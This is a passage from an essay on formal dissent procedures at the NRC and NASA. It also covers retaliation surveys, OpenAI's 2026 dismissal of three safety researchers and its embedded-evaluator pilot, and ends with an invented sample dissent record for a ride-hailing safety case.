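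In 2013 Peck filed a differing professional opinion, arguing that the plant should not run until its owner had shown this. The panel disagreed, concluding that the newly studied faults would produce no more shaking than the Hosgri fault, for which the NRC had already assessed the plant. The office head accepted that conclusion. In September 2014 the executive director rejected Peck's appeal, and the plant kept running.

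The NRC then released the case file, though the Associated Press had already reported the DPO's contents in August. The release was useful even though Peck lost, because outsiders could see that the two sides disagreed mainly about which earthquake standard in the licence applied, and could judge the agency's answer. No earthquake has since tested the equipment severely enough to show who was right. Everyone who ruled on the objection worked for the agency that had issued the original report.

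### Results and costs

Formal objections are rare. An NRC chart of refusals to concur from 2007 to 2019 has a scale that stops at 25 a year, while the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions each year. The NRC does not appear to publish how often either procedure changes a decision.

The NRC could work out part of the answer from its own forms. The cover sheet for a refusal to concur, which the NRC keeps, records whether the employee eventually concurred, accepted some changes but still objected, or kept objecting. Readers of the final document can't count the successes, because if changes to a draft satisfy the employee, the official copy must carry no sign that anybody objected.

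*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reviewed both procedures for the NRC. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the agency should keep them even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal way to state their views and get a response. They also thought the number of filings is a poor measure of quality, since it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Both points are fair, but Harrison also lists better-informed decisions as an aim of the procedures. The NRC could test whether they achieve this by counting changed decisions and checking, some years later, which rejected warnings came true.

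The main drawbacks are delay and the demand on experts' time. If three panel members each spent a quarter of their time on a case for 75 business days, they would use about 56 working days in total. The target times for the decision and the appeal, plus the 15 days for filing the appeal, add up to 227 business days, or more than ten months. Harrison collected over 400 concerns about the procedures, and the agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness.

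A case from 2008 took longer than the current goals allow. It concerned how the NRC was closing a safety issue about debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling water. *Ad Hoc Review Panel* (Leeds, 2008) records that Eric Leeds, head of the reactor office, appointed three colleagues to the panel on 4 November 2008. On 9 July 2009, Leeds sent the executive director a statement of views on the appeal, according to the document list in NRC (2010). The agency released the file on 1 June 2010, almost 19 months after Leeds appointed the panel.

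The 2023 rules let managers act at once on an urgent safety concern and added the ten-day attempt at informal settlement. Harrison's interviewees had wanted the effort spent on each case to match its importance, without making cases harder to file. This is better than restricting filing, which would also keep out serious objections that look minor at first. The procedures still needed attention in June 2025, when former commissioners, managers and staff discussed how to improve them at a workshop. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes the discussion.

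### NASA's three choices

Under NASA's rules for managing space flight programmes, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. The team member decides whether an issue is important enough to warrant a dissent.

When there is time, both sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. It goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is told that the dispute exists. In an emergency, they can present the case orally and write it up later. Managers record their decision, send it to the dissenter and add it to the programme's records. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can keep appealing, up to NASA's Administrator.

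The joint document is better than separate statements because each side has to accept or dispute the other's facts before anyone senior reads them. Notifying a second level of management also makes it harder for one manager to suppress an objection.

Both space shuttle disasters show why formal dissent matters. On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching because cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it over their engineers' objections. A seal failed, and all seven crew members died. The presidential commission that investigated found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know that the engineers still opposed it.

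In January 2003, insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue them. One engineer drafted an email calling that decision wrong but never sent it to the managers. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia investigators recommended a technical authority independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. NASA created separate lines of authority for engineering and safety, and later wrote a dissent procedure into its programme rules. A dissenting engineer can now go to a senior engineer whose job doesn't depend on launching on time. This could have helped the Thiokol engineers, whose objection did not reach NASA's top managers, but it would help less when an engineer is afraid to email an objection in the first place.

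The option to disagree but support a decision is useful because a team can't stop for every doubt. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had dealt with a remaining foam hazard on its fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch. Both officials accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely in July.

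The safe return did not prove the two officials wrong, since a launch with a 1% chance of disaster would still end well 99 times in 100. It is therefore important to record an objection even when the objector supports the decision. The officials' positions were on record because they gave them at a formal review. A junior engineer who makes the same choice in an ordinary meeting may leave no record.

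Harrison compared the two agencies and noted that NASA accepts anonymous objections and has an ombudsman, a neutral official who helps settle disputes. Harrison recommended one for the NRC too. Both agencies measured their procedures only through staff survey questions, which can detect fear but not whether dissent improved any decisions.

### Fear of retaliation

The NRC forbids managers and colleagues to punish anyone for using either procedure, and forbids managers to count it against an employee in an appraisal. Staff who suspect retaliation can file a grievance or complain to the agency's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal body. The rules still allow action against someone who has objected if the reason is unrelated, since otherwise objecting would protect an employee from any discipline. Proving that an action was related is hard, and an employee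 who never gets a promotion or an interesting assignment may have no written decision to challenge.

Many staff did not trust these protections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports the following results from the agency's 2015 survey.

| Staff response | Share |
|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 77% |
| They can raise any concern without fear of retaliation | 68% |
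| The truth can go up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 64% |
| In the past year they had heard of someone suffering for a differing view | 20% |

Many of the fifth of staff counted in the last figure could have heard about the same case rather than seen separate ones. The figure may still explain some of the fear, since one well-known case can discourage a whole office. The *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016), from the agency's own Office of the Inspector General, placed the procedures for differing views among the three areas with most room for improvement.

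People who had filed a DPO answered more negatively. According to Utility Dive, everyone who responded to a 2016 survey of them felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns that only one person may have responded, although it had heard from more than one filer who reported bad consequences.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that only 15% of staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through a DPO. Fear is unlikely to be the only reason. Some employees would presumably rather talk to a manager than start a procedure that may last ten months, and Harrison notes that others stay silent because they do not expect a good decision. These surveys are about a decade old, so they can't show how staff feel under the current rules.

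An agency could check for retaliation by comparing the promotions and appraisals of people who objected with those of similar colleagues over several years. The NRC's rules already provide for counting retaliation complaints and confirmed cases, but those counts leave out anyone too frightened to complain.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

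The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

The two sides differ partly about which channels the researchers were allowed to use. The NRC's rules are clearer on this. Staff can discuss an open DPO with colleagues, must follow agency policies before releasing information to the public, and have a separate right to take safety concerns to the inspector general or Congress. An AI company could specify which outside evaluators its researchers may approach and what they may share. It would still have to protect people who used those channels to say something unwelcome.

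In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations, including METR, carry out assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for dispute resolution, discussions with employees and publication. Dispute resolution creates a record of dissent only if both sides must write down their disagreements, answer each other and keep the exchange.

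One of the four has a way to make some disagreements public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo could therefore tell readers if it thought a restriction had weakened its findings, which most overruled employees cannot do. But this right does not oblige OpenAI to reply.

Assessors also can't object to what they never see. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement falls short of that promise.

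### A specimen dissent record

The example record below has invented details. It continues the case of the drowsy ride-hailing driver, whose suspension a manager lifted the next morning.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Case | Passenger report received on Friday 6 November 2026 at 22:41 |
| Score | 0.03 from scorer version 4.2; review threshold 0.01; recommended action: warning letter |
| What the reviewer saw, and when | Score, recommendation and message at 22:55; GPS trace and driver's hours at 23:05; phone call with the passenger at 23:10 |
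| What the reviewer could not see | The driver's account, any medical condition, and hours worked for other companies |
| Reviewer's own judgement | About a 20% chance of serious harm if the driver works again before resting; suspended the driver at 23:25 |
| Decision in dispute | The operations manager lifted the suspension on Saturday at 09:10 |
| Reasons for the dissent | The passenger had to shout twice to wake the driver. The GPS trace shows two sudden drops in speed at the times the passenger gave. The driver had been online for 14 hours, which the scorer does not take into account. |
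| Proposed alternative | Keep the suspension until the driver has had 24 hours off and passed a medical check |
| Manager's reply | Saturday, 10:05: "He denies falling asleep, has slept since and has no earlier complaints. We are short of drivers." |
| Decision on the dissent | The head of safety, who had no part in the earlier decisions, restored the suspension on Saturday at 11:30. The manager's reply did not address the 14 hours, and a shortage of drivers does not make this one safer. |
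| What would reopen the case | Another report of fatigue on any account the driver uses; a crash; more than 12 hours online in a day; evidence that the passenger was mistaken; a change in the company's fatigue rules |
| Who checks for this | A named safety analyst, with an automatic alert on the driver's accounts; next review on 6 February 2027 |

A real record would name everyone involved. The entries for the disputed decision, the reasons, the alternative and the answer follow the NRC's forms. The scorer's version and the order of events matter only because software was involved. This reviewer saw the score of 0.03 before phoning the passenger, which may have biased the 20% estimate downward.

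The entry on missing information shows the next person what to look for. The NRC reopens an old objection if significant new information appears, but somebody has to notice that information. Listing specific events in advance allows software to monitor for most of them.

The company can't wait ten months for an answer, because the driver could be back on the road the same day. It could follow the NRC, which normally holds a document until someone has answered the objection, and keep the more cautious decision in force while the head of safety considers the case. A harmless driver would lose some income in the meantime, so the head of safety should have to answer within hours.

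Records like this would take little time if reviewers kept them for serious disagreements. If reviewers dissented in 1% of the company's 2,088 reviews a year, and the reviewer, the manager and the head of safety each spent half an hour on every dissent, the 21 records would take about 31 hours a year. Some managers would still rather leave no record, so the company should require a written reason before anyone lifts a reviewer's suspension.
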